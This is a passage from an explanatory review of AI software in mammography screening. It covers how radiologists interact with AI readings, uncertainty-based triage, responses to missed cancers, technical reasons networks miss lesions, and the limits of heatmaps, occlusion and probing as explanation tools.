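*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) tested whether it helps to tell radiologists that the first reading came from AI. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for 220 women. For each case, the study randomized whether the first reader was the AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which it was. The second reader always saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision.

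Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a human, and 13.6% when they did not. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Most of this advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms. Second readers caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers, AI and human combined, had left unmarked. The study doesn't establish that disclosure helps second readers find cancers the AI has missed.

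Second readers also made the opposite error, dismissing 13 correct AI marks on cancers but no correct marks from a human first reader. Distrust of AI can't fully explain this, because in six of the 13 cases the radiologists didn't know whether the mark came from AI. The lesions were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The AI's many false alarms may have made its correct marks easier to ignore.

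In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged. The researchers cautioned, in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that this may be because the signs were fainter, not because the radiologists mistrusted the AI. The multi-society statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls the rejection of automated advice "algorithmic aversion". A service that warns its readers about an AI miss should take care not to encourage this, because readers who distrust the software could dismiss some of the cancers that only it flags.

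### Letting the system decide only when it is certain

Another approach is to let the software decide alone when its output is stable and send the other examinations to radiologists. A milder version is already in use. In PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, the software labelled examinations as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high and gave no prediction for the rest, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

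Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University tested the stronger version on past examinations. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a system with two outputs, a score for the probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. A confident low score clears the woman, a confident high score recalls her, and an uncertain result goes to two radiologists. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the mean score for the most suspicious region. For a mean probability *p*, the usual definition is

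H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy peaks at 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. An average of several estimates can be close to 0 only if nearly all of them are low, so low entropy means the estimates agree. The published scores don't fit this formula directly, presumably because the software puts them on a different scale.

The researchers used 41,469 Dutch examinations, with 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers. They set the cutoffs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The system would have decided 38% of examinations alone. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and the cancer detection rate would have been 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The area under the curve was 0.96 for outputs classed as certain and 0.87 for those classed as uncertain, so the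 certainty measure separated more reliable outputs from less reliable ones.

It would also have sent radiologists two invasive cancers that scored 40 and 44, too low for a recall, because their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98. Only one of the roughly 166 screen-detected cancers in the test half would have been missed. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ in a 52-year-old woman, visible as calcifications. The software scored it at 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. One radiologist had seen nothing suspicious, the second had flagged it, and arbitration had led to a recall.

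One loss in 166 is a good result, but this safeguard can't catch a cancer with a low score and low uncertainty, because both are calculated from the same output. If the network barely responds to a lesion, the score is close to zero, the entropy is low, and the case counts as certain. Averaging several networks helps only if they make different errors. A system of this kind would probably have missed the five Norwegian cancers with the lowest possible score, described in the previous section.

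Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain. Radiologists therefore mainly read cases that are hard for both them and the AI. If the AI confidently gives a low score to a mass that radiologists would find obvious, no radiologist reads the examination.

A framework presented at the RSNA conference in late 2026 keeps the radiologist in charge of every examination and classes the AI's results as reliable positive, reliable negative or uncertain. When a result is uncertain, radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with the framework (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and the area under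 the curve did not differ significantly.

That is a large gain, but the test set must have contained a very high share of cancers. About a third of the examinations that unaided readers called negative were of women with cancer, compared with roughly one in 1,000 in ordinary screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said the framework needs larger studies. A miss reported with high confidence could be more dangerous than a miss by ordinary software, because the radiologist would see an explicit message that the negative result is reliable.

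### Measures to take while the cause is unknown

If the software alone clears low-scoring examinations, the safest immediate step is to return them to radiologists. In one large study, software rated 58.2% of two-dimensional mammograms as low risk, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). At that rate, radiologists would have 5,820 more readings for every 10,000 women. Readers in the English experiment spent a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks. At that pace, the extra readings would take about 40 hours, not counting discussions or recalls. A service that uses triage would add a similar amount of reading if it restored the second radiologist for low scores.

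The service can limit the extra work by restoring human reading only where it suspects a problem. This is easiest when the technical checks point to a particular machine or software version, because the image headers identify the affected examinations. If the service suspects that the AI misses a type of lesion, selecting the examinations is much harder, because someone has to look at each image to know whether the lesion is there.

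Lowering the threshold is simpler, but it usually increases false alarms, and the increase can be large. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that counting intermediate-risk results as positive raised one system's sensitivity from 74.4% to 94.0% and its recall rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a recall rate of 7.2%. A lower threshold would help with cancers that score just below the current one, but a cancer that scores 3 out of 100 would still fall below any threshold a service could practically use.

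Changing how radiologists use the output costs less. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads*, Pesapane recommends forming an opinion before opening the AI result and writing one line about every disagreement. Because the Milan readers often changed correct answers after seeing the AI result, a service could also require a second radiologist's agreement before anyone withdraws an initial suspicion, though this would mean more discussions. Recalling every woman whom either reader flags would avoid the discussions but lead to many unnecessary recalls.

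Switching the software off is the most drastic option, and it can also lead to missed cancers. In MASAI, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 4.9 with standard double reading, a difference of about 14 per 10,000. Cancers that the AI misses and radiologists catch are rarer, at roughly five to eight per 10,000 in the screening studies covered earlier, and radiologists would still catch many of these with the software on if they read every examination. The benefit to women is probably smaller than 14 per 10,000 suggests, since the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers among some 53,000 women. Even so, a single unexplained miss is a weak reason to switch off software that radiologists use as an aid. The reason is much stronger if the flag rate has dropped sharply after a machine update, because the software may then be missing cancers of every kind.

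## Why a network can pass over what a radiologist sees

If the files and settings are in order, the cause must be in the network or in the information it received. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a network might give a low score to a cancer that a radiologist sees. They have demonstrated most of these in research networks, whose training data can be inspected, but nobody seems to have traced a particular miss by a commercial product to any of them. An investigator outside the company usually has only images and scores, so a proposed cause is most useful if it predicts something the investigator can check with those.

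### Rare lesions and average accuracy

Training adjusts the weights a little for each example, so a rare kind of lesion has little influence on the finished network. Even a large training set can contain few examples of such a lesion. In the test set used in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022), only four of 62 breasts with cancer showed architectural distortion. At that rate, 10,000 cancers, roughly the number in MammoScreen's training data, would include about 650 distortions, and far fewer that were also faint, in dense tissue and near the edge of the image.

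The usual training objective adds to the problem. It minimises the average error over all the examples, so every error counts the same, as Makino and colleagues point out. Suppose each kind of case *g* makes up a share *p*<sub>g</sub> of the training set and has an average error *L*<sub>g</sub>. The training procedure then minimises

*L* = Σ *p*<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>.

Suppose unusual lesions make up 1% of the examples and have an average error of 1.50, while everything else averages 0.20. The overall average is then 0.213. Cutting the error on the unusual lesions to 0.60 lowers the overall average to 0.204, while cutting the error on everything else to 0.19 lowers it to 0.203. If the network can't do both, training favours the second change, even though the first would matter much more to a woman with an unusual cancer.

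Developers can correct for the rarity of cancer as a whole. For example, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) put 20 positive cases in every training batch of 80. But a kind of cancer that is rare among positive cases will still be rare among those 20. Some training methods minimise the error for whichever group has the worst results, but the developer usually has to define the groups first, and a broad label such as "mass" can combine several groups.

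If a shortage of examples or an averaging objective causes the misses, the miss rate should rise as lesions get rarer in the training data, even for lesions that radiologists find easy. The manufacturer could distinguish these causes by running the network on its own training examples. A network with too few examples may score those few correctly and still fail on new ones. If the objective is the cause, the network should do badly on the training examples too. Neither cause explains the six spiculated masses in Malmö very well, because any large training set should contain many similar masses.

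### Labels that do not say where the cancer is

The New York University (NYU) dataset used in the study by Makino and colleagues contains 229,426 examinations, with labels that record whether each breast had a malignant or benign finding. Training on such a label can raise the score for an image, but the label doesn't show which of several million pixels the score should depend on. The network has to narrow that down from many examples.

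In *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues tested how small an object a network can learn to detect when the training labels don't mark where it is. They scattered handwritten digits over an image and trained networks to report whether a 3 was among them. They kept the digits the same size but enlarged the image from 64 pixels across to 1,024 and added more digits, so the 3 filled a smaller share of it. With about 11,000 training images, the networks did reasonably well as long as the 3 filled more than 0.3% of the image. Below that, their accuracy was poor or no better than guessing. In a similar test on microscope images of tissue, the limit was about 1%. More training images helped, but the number needed rose steeply as the object got smaller.

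Many breast cancers are in this range. The AI-missed cancers that van Winkel and colleagues studied had a median size of 9 mm. A round cancer of that size fills about 0.13% of a 20 by 25 cm image, while the median human-missed cancer would fill about 0.7%.

Digits are only a rough analogy for tumours, and commercial developers can have far more examples or mark the lesions in them. If the misses are caused by labels that don't show where the cancer is, small cancers should score low even when they are conspicuous. Some high scores should also be based on parts of the image away from the cancer, because training never penalised that. Retraining the same network with the lesions outlined should help.

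### Detail lost when the image shrinks

Networks designed for photographs handle images with about a hundredth as many pixels as a mammogram, according to *Large-scale mammography CAD with Deformable Conv-Nets* (2019). Memory limits therefore force developers to shrink the mammogram or simplify the network. The same paper estimates that some malignant calcifications are visible only at a resolution of about 0.05 mm, which requires an image of roughly 4,000 by 5,000 pixels. If a developer shrinks that image to 1,600 pixels along its longer side, each pixel covers about 0.16 mm. At 512 pixels, each covers almost half a millimetre, and a speck of calcium smaller than that blends into its surroundings. *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) adds that a network can learn which details to keep as it condenses an image, whereas shrinking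 the image beforehand discards details whether or not they matter.

Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, measured how much accuracy detectors lose at lower resolution when the rest of the set-up is fixed. They trained 18 mass detectors at six image sizes, from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280 pixels, and tested them on 219 mammograms with masses. Their accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector's boxes closely overlap the true ones and it adds few false boxes. For the smallest third of the masses, the median rose from 0.367 at the lowest resolution to 0.441 at the highest. It rose by only 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones. On one mammogram with two small masses side by side, one of nine detectors found both at the lowest resolution, and seven of nine did at the highest.

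The small masses still had the lowest median at every image size, so shrinking the images explains only part of the difficulty. The medians cover only the better combinations of detector and image size, because Buyukdemirci and Saritas excluded 51 of the 108 for scoring below 0.60. *SCREENet* (2020) reports a larger effect. The area under the curve fell from 0.906 to 0.868 when the researchers halved the resolution, and to 0.817 when they reduced it further. But the same three figures appear in the paper for an experiment on the size of the training set, so one set may be a copying error.

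Shrinking the images probably doesn't cause most misses. If it did, calcifications should be affected most, but they accounted for few of the Korea University misses and none of those in Malmö. Detail lost in shrinking is a more plausible explanation for misses of small masses.

Some developers instead cut the mammogram into small patches at full resolution. This keeps the detail but removes the surroundings, so a network that analyzes one patch at a time can't detect that an area of tissue has no counterpart in the other breast. Cropping can also cut off lesions at the edge of the image, so *Large-scale mammography CAD* avoided random crops during training. Such cropping might have contributed to the Korean misses outside the usual gland area, but nobody seems to have tested that.

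### Information the network never received

A radiologist may have caught the cancer with help from an earlier mammogram, the other breast, the other view or a reported symptom. *Towards Transparency* (Kim, Shnitman and colleagues, 2022), the DeepHealth analysis described earlier, has the largest relevant set of misses, 160 of 2,358 cancers from 137 American sites. Radiologists had earlier mammograms for 86.3% of the missed cancers and 78.6% of the detected ones, a small difference in the expected direction. Asymmetries, which radiologists identify by comparing the two breasts, made a larger difference. The published percentages imply that the software missed nearly one in five cancers with an asymmetry and about one in 20 of the others.

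*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the British evaluation covered earlier, found that Google's system did particularly well at women's first screening, with 39.3% fewer recalls and 8.8% higher detection. These women normally have no earlier mammogram for radiologists to compare, so radiologists lose that advantage over the software. The women are also younger, so the lack of earlier images may not be the only reason.

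Earlier mammograms don't always help radiologists find more cancers. In a test reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2024), eight readers judged 72 mammograms, and access to earlier images raised their specificity from 76.3% to 91.1% without affecting cancer detection. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, describes mixed results from other studies. In one, readers raised more false alarms when they saw an apparent change. In another, having several earlier mammograms was associated with fewer recalls and more detected cancers.

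Better specificity could still help software miss fewer cancers. If comparison with earlier images lowers the scores of harmless spots that haven't changed, the manufacturer can lower the threshold without adding false alarms, and the software will flag some cancers that used to fall just below it. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) supports the general idea. This network combines the current mammogram with up to four earlier ones and consistently predicted cancer better with the earlier images than without them. Earlier images alone worked less well. But the researchers built the network to estimate risk, so its results may not apply to finding a particular lesion.

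An investigator can recover some of this information by running the woman's earlier mammograms through the same software version. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Sarah Hickman and colleagues found that scores from three AI systems rose over the ten years before a cancer diagnosis and stayed level in people without cancer. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* (2026) describes a 75-year-old woman whose five-year risk score was 2.0 in 2015, 3.6 in 2021 and 15.3 in 2022, when a new mass appeared. If a missed cancer's score had risen from 1 to 8 but stayed below a threshold of 10, a system that compared examinations might have flagged it. A flat score would suggest that the network did not respond to whatever had changed.

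Even a network that receives all four views may not compare them. The main network in *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) has separate branches for the craniocaudal and mediolateral oblique views and averages their predictions, so it can't check whether a spot on one view matches a spot on the other. If one branch scores a cancer 0.7 and the other scores it 0.1, the average is only 0.4. *Multi-View Hypercomplex Learning for Breast Cancer Screening* (2022) cites research in which networks given several views did worse than a counterpart given one view.

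Researchers seem to have measured the effect of missing symptoms much less. The most direct check for any kind of missing information is the blind reading described earlier, provided the radiologists get only what the software received.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists examples from other research, including chest drains and side markers on X-rays, surgical ink on photographs of skin, and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner. Doctors use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain. A network that responds to the drain will do well in tests, but it may miss an untreated collapsed lung.

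The opposite error occurs when the feature is present without the disease. Makino and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical ink with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external test.

Public mammography datasets contain many potential shortcuts. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, gave a simple classifier only information that should have nothing to do with cancer. In one Saudi dataset, the size and shape of the image file separated suspicious from normal mammograms perfectly in one copy (area under the curve 1.00) and almost perfectly in another (0.98). When the researchers resized all the images in the second copy to the same dimensions, four simple texture measures still gave 0.85. In part of a Chinese dataset, the serial number in the patient's identifier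 predicted cancer with an area under the curve of 0.99.

Three other datasets passed the few checks that the researchers ran. The researchers work for a company, and they added the serial-number check after the Chinese data had passed the checks they had planned. Their results show that a network could score well on some public datasets without recognising cancer, but not that any commercial product does this.

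Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues came closer to showing how a shortcut could make software miss cancers. They used 5,997 examinations from a Canadian screening programme, of which 149 were suspicious enough for a recall. They first trained a classifier on these data alone, and it reached an area under the curve of 0.737 on held-out examinations. They then added abnormal cases from a Chinese dataset, a collection of scanned films, or both, but all the normal examples still came from Canada.

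Adding more abnormal examples made the classifier worse. The area under the curve fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity dropped from 66% to between 53% and 55%, and specificity hardly changed. A likely reason is that every image from outside Canada was abnormal, so a foreign-looking image predicted the abnormal label. A suspicious Canadian mammogram lacks that look, so it may score lower.

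The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which of the three datasets an image came from. It was almost always right, even though all the images had been processed the same way. The screening classifier could therefore have used differences between the datasets, but this doesn't prove that it did. The added lesions were also more obvious than typical screening findings, which alone might have made the classifier worse at recognising subtle ones. The experiment used a single fixed network, and the test set could have held only about 30 suspicious examinations. Even so, adding another hospital's cases of a rare lesion to the training data could do harm if normal images from that hospital aren't added too.

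Similar problems can affect other scans. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined over 100 features of patients, machines and imaging protocols in breast MRI and found that the two dominant false signals were the scanner's magnet strength and the image's orientation. If a shortcut caused a set of misses, the misses should cluster by site, machine or image format, and not by type of lesion.

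### How blurring affected radiologists and networks

Makino and colleagues investigated whether networks and radiologists rely on the same features of an image. They blurred the images from 720 NYU screening examinations, covering 1,440 breasts, 62 of them with cancer, to see whether the networks' or the radiologists' judgement got worse.

The blurring worked by removing fine detail. A mathematical operation called a Fourier transform breaks an image down into waves, with short waves carrying fine detail and long waves carrying broad shapes. The researchers multiplied each wave of frequency *D* by

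exp(−*D*² / 2*D*₀²),

which weakens short waves most. A smaller *D*₀ gives a stronger blur, and a wave with *D* = *D*₀ keeps about 61% of its strength. They used nine settings, one with no blur and eight corresponding to wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm on the breast.

Ten radiologists each read all 720 examinations once, at a randomly chosen setting, and judged whether each breast had cancer. The networks scored every examination at all nine settings. The researchers used two network designs and trained five copies of each. One design zooms in on suspicious regions but processes one image at a time, while the other processes several views together without zooming.

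Because no radiologist saw the same examination at two settings, the researchers used a statistical model to fill the gaps. For reader *r*, case *n*, blur setting *s* and lesion group *g*, it gives

P(reader calls cancer) = σ(*b*<sub>g</sub> + *μ*<sub>n</sub> + *γ*<sub>s,g</sub> + *ν*<sub>r,g</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The subgroup bias *b* reflects how readily readers call cancer in that lesion group, and the case bias *μ* reflects how suspicious the particular case looks. The reader effect *ν* reflects one reader's habits with that group, and the filter effect *γ* is the change due to blurring. If *b*, *μ* and *ν* add up to 1 and *γ* is 0, the chance of a cancer call is 73%. A *γ* of −1.5 lowers the sum to −0.5 and the chance to 38%.

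The researchers estimated *γ* to see how blurring changed confidence. They also measured how well each reader's predictions separated cancers from other cases, because a reader can become less confident about every case without getting worse at telling cancers from the rest.

For calcifications, blurring reduced both confidence and separation in radiologists and networks. This result does not show whether they use the same features. For soft tissue lesions, a group that combined masses, asymmetries and distortions, blurring reduced both measures in the networks but barely affected the radiologists. The networks had relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. When the researchers pooled the two lesion groups, radiologists and networks looked equally sensitive to blurring.

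Seven radiologists then drew boxes around up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the examinations. The researchers blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside reduced the networks' ability to distinguish cancers about as much as blurring the whole image, and blurring the inside had less effect. Much of the fine detail the networks used therefore seems to lie outside the areas radiologists found suspicious.

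When the researchers trained new networks on blurred images, the networks identified soft tissue cancers about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. For these cancers, most of the original decline therefore came from testing networks on images unlike their training data, not from the loss of essential information. For calcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, so blurring probably removed information that the networks needed.

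A network of this kind could miss a cancer if a radiologist can plainly see the outline of a mass but the fine pattern that usually accompanies cancer is absent or altered. If so, slightly blurring or sharpening the image should change the network's score but not radiologists' opinions. The machine update in Aberdeen also affected the network more than radiologists, although it raised scores instead of lowering them.

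The study tested only research models, and all the images came from one institution. Only 30 of the cancers were soft tissue lesions, so a small effect on radiologists could have gone unnoticed. The blurring was artificial, although patient movement can also blur a mammogram. Blurring the area outside the boxes also made most of the image unfamiliar to the network, which might have reduced accuracy even if the network relied mainly on the lesion. The most important limit is that the researchers compared averages and did not try to explain why a network missed any particular cancer.

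### Texture, edges and newer networks

Makino and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because networks tend to rely on texture more than shape. The idea of a texture bias comes from experiments with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, arguing that the mixed pictures unfairly favored texture because it covered the background as well as the object.

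Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from photographs of everyday objects. When they smoothed away the texture, an older convolutional network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes, it kept only 28%. The 20 people who took the same test kept 98% of their accuracy with the texture smoothed away and 76% with the squares shuffled. The researchers conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

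Burgert and colleagues removed texture with a method that largely preserves edges, whereas the New York blur softened both edges and texture. The New York result may therefore mean that the mammography networks relied on fine edges, such as the thin lines of a distortion, and not on texture.

Newer networks came closer to the human results. With the squares shuffled, the older design kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with a modern procedure, and a network trained on both images and text kept 76%, the same as the human participants. But these tests used photographs, and the medical images in the study did not include mammograms. Nobody seems to have repeated the New York experiment with newer networks or commercial mammography software, so it is unclear whether a current product would show the same difference from radiologists.

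### Observations that separate the causes

Several of these causes can produce the same kind of miss. A small cancer could score low because the image was shrunk, because the network was trained on labels without locations, or because the cancer is hard to see. Some of the observations in the table require a group of misses or the manufacturer's help, while others can be made from a single case. Inserting an artificial lesion into an image can test some of the causes more directly, as a later section explains.

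| Possible cause | Observations that would support it | Observations that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | The miss rate rises as lesion types get rarer in the training data, and the network scores its training examples correctly but fails on new ones | The training data contain many similar lesions |
| Training for average accuracy | The network fails on this lesion type even in its training data, and giving the type more weight in retraining helps | Extra weight makes no difference |
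| Labels without locations | Small but conspicuous lesions score low, and some high scores come from the wrong place | The developer already trained the network with outlined lesions |
| Shrunken images | Small lesions and calcifications account for most misses, and the same design does better at higher resolution | Radiologists can still see the cancer on an equally shrunken copy |
| Patches or cropping | Misses are mostly asymmetries, large lesions or lesions near the edge | The whole lesion fits within one patch and still scores low |
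| Missing earlier images, views or symptoms | Radiologists who receive only the software's inputs also miss the cancer | Most of those radiologists catch it |
| A shortcut | Misses cluster by site, machine or image format, and changing the irrelevant feature changes the score | The same lesion type causes misses at every site |
| Reliance on fine detail that radiologists do not need | Slight blurring or sharpening changes the score but not radiologists' opinions | The score barely changes |

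## What explanation tools can say about a miss

The observations in the table above come from outside the network. Explanation tools are meant to show what happened inside it, or at least which parts of an image affected the score. They work best on false alarms. If the software has marked a harmless crossing of blood vessels, the investigator can see from the mark what probably triggered it. A missed cancer usually has no mark, so the investigator has to find out why a visible lesion did not raise the score.

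A network may miss a cancer because its early operations never responded to the lesion, or because they did respond but later operations gave the lesion too little weight or let other evidence outweigh it. The score is low in both cases, but the first probably calls for sharper input images or more training examples, while changing the last layers or the threshold might be enough to fix the second.

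### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours an image according to how much each region influenced the score. The most common method, Grad-CAM, needs the image and access to the network's weights. It uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears. For each grid *k*, the method measures how much the cancer score *z* would change if the grid's values *A* rose slightly, and averages this over the grid's *N* cells:

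*α*<sub>k</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ∂*z*/∂*A*<sub>k,i</sub>.

It then adds up the weighted grids at each cell *i* and replaces negative totals with zero:

*H*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *α*<sub>k</sub> *A*<sub>k,i</sub>).

That last step can hide the network's response to a missed cancer. Suppose that, in the cell over the cancer, a pattern that raises the score has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5, and a pattern that lowers it has a value of 0.9 and a weight of −0.6. The total is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14, so the map is blank there. The network responded to the cancer, but the pattern that lowers the score outweighed the one that raises it. The map would look the same if the network had not responded to the cancer at all. The standard map omits negative totals, but a developer can display them.

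The colours in a saliency map can also mislead. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* (Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues, 2023) rescaled each map so that its highest value was 1. After such rescaling, even an image with a score close to zero has a bright spot, although the spot may have had almost no effect on the score.

### How often heatmaps point to the cancer

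Early tests of heatmaps were discouraging. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that even untrained networks can produce reassuring heatmaps. In 2019, Gu and Tresp altered images just enough to make a network give wrong answers, and the heatmaps from common methods hardly changed. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam describe both studies in an article reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021).

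Pertuz and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from four research systems with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around 370 views of cancers. On a scale from 0% (no overlap) to 100% (perfect overlap), the systems' medians ranged from 4.2% to 38.0%, even though the researchers had chosen each map's cutoff to maximize overlap. The system that was best at detecting cancer had the lowest overlap. Pertuz and colleagues concluded that such systems draw on large areas of the breast. But all four did poorly on these Finnish mammograms, with areas under the curve of about 0.53 to 0.69, so we may learn little from these maps about a system that works well.

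Another common test, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest point of the map falls on the lesion. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies. In one of them, by Cerekci and colleagues, three related methods hit the lesion 30% to 41% of the time. Counting only the cancers the network had classified correctly raised these figures by no more than one percentage point, so missed cancers were not the main reason for the low scores.

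Some studies report much better results. In *Deep transfer learning for breast cancer detection in underserved regions*, 29 of 34 maps lay mainly inside the mass. But each map covered only a selected region of the mammogram, which makes overlap with the mass more likely.

The most careful recent test of saliency maps, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), used 1,345 views of cancers from a collection of digitised films. Jaheen trained three network designs to tell malignant from benign lesions and counted a hit if the map's peak fell within 5 mm of the radiologist's outline. Grad-CAM hit 58% of lesions in less dense breasts and 44% in dense ones.

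Much of this gap came from differences in lesion type. Calcifications were more common in the dense breasts, and the maps marked them less clearly than masses. When Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences between the cases, the gap in hits fell from 14.1 to 7.6 per 100 cancers. The remaining gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A dull heatmap over a cancer in a dense breast therefore doesn't by itself show that the density dulled the map.

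When a map's peak misses the cancer, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. Jaheen tested this by removing the most highlighted pixels and, separately, the least highlighted ones. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the score more. The maps therefore marked areas that affected the networks' scores, even though about half of the Grad-CAM peaks were off the cancer.

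When Jaheen also replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, the difference between dense and less dense breasts disappeared. That difference therefore depended on what the networks had learned. But when Jaheen retrained the networks from different random starting points, the adjusted Grad-CAM gap varied as much between training runs as between designs, so a heatmap from one version of a product may be a poor guide to the next version.

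Few researchers have looked at heatmaps of missed cancers. *AI calls the bluff* shows heatmaps of three triple-negative cancers that a network classed as benign. *Quantum-SpinalNet* describes the heatmaps of missed cancers as fainter and more spread out, but still close to the lesion. If that were generally true, the networks would have responded to many missed cancers, but too weakly. The evidence is weak, though, because it rests on impressions from looking at the maps.

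### Covering up the lesion

Occlusion hides part of the image and measures how the score changes. It doesn't need the network's weights, so a hospital could try it on a commercial product that accepts altered files. Jaheen moved a blurred 12.5 mm window across each mammogram in 6 mm steps and recorded how far the score fell at each position.

When the cancer's position is known, the investigator can go straight to it. Jaheen filled in the lesion and a 5 mm margin using the surrounding tissue, then did the same to as many as five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The network's reliance on the lesion is

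*R* = (fall in score after filling in the lesion) − (average fall after filling in the other areas).

If *R* is above zero, the lesion raised the score, but not enough to flag the case. If *R* is about zero, the lesion made no measurable difference. If *R* is negative, the network scored the image higher without the lesion. Jaheen measured the score before the network converts it to a probability, which helps with misses because changes in a probability near zero are hard to see. A product that reports only whole numbers from 1 to 10 could hide these changes completely.

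Jaheen's networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, even after an exploratory adjustment for case mix. This suggests that the weaker heatmaps partly reflected a real difference in how the networks reached their scores. Most of the remaining gap in the occlusion maps came from one of the three network designs, so a finding about one network may not apply to another trained on the same images.

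Filled-in tissue can differ from the real tissue a network was trained on, and the comparison areas only partly correct for this. Occlusion also measures only the effect on the final score, so if *R* is zero, the network may never have detected the lesion, or may have detected it internally without using it in the score.

### Reading a finding from the internal layers

A probe can help separate those two explanations. Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, *h*. The researcher collects these lists for many images with and without a finding and trains a simple classifier on them:

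*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous section, and *w* and *b* are weights that the researcher fits while leaving the network unchanged. If *p* separates new cases well, that layer contains information about the finding. Probing requires the network's internal numbers, so the manufacturer usually has to help.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used a probe to study missed cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it) rather than cancer. They showed several small vision-language models 432 chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for every X-ray, including those with the 144 largest pneumothoraces. Rewording the question didn't help much. Qwen answered "no" under all four wordings, and HuatuoGPT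 stayed close to chance.

A probe on the last layer separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one, with an area under the curve of 0.72 for Qwen, 0.75 for HuatuoGPT and 0.85 for Lingshu. Lingshu is built on the same base as the other two models and detected 86% of the cases. In another dataset, the finding was easiest to read in Qwen's first layer and became harder to read towards the output, while in Lingshu it was strongest in the late layers. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models, Qwen and HuatuoGPT, represent the finding and then suppress it.

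That conclusion may be too strong, because the probe may have relied on chest drains, the shortcut described earlier. In the other dataset, removing the cases with a visible drain lowered Lingshu's result from 0.79 to 0.60 and brought both failing models below 0.5, although only 92 drain-free cases remained. Kale and Bajwa rely on the radiologists' outlines to resolve this, but the outlines prove only that a pneumothorax was present, and the same images may also show drains. Even if the probe detected the collapsed lung, it can't show that the model used that information, as Kale and Bajwa acknowledge.

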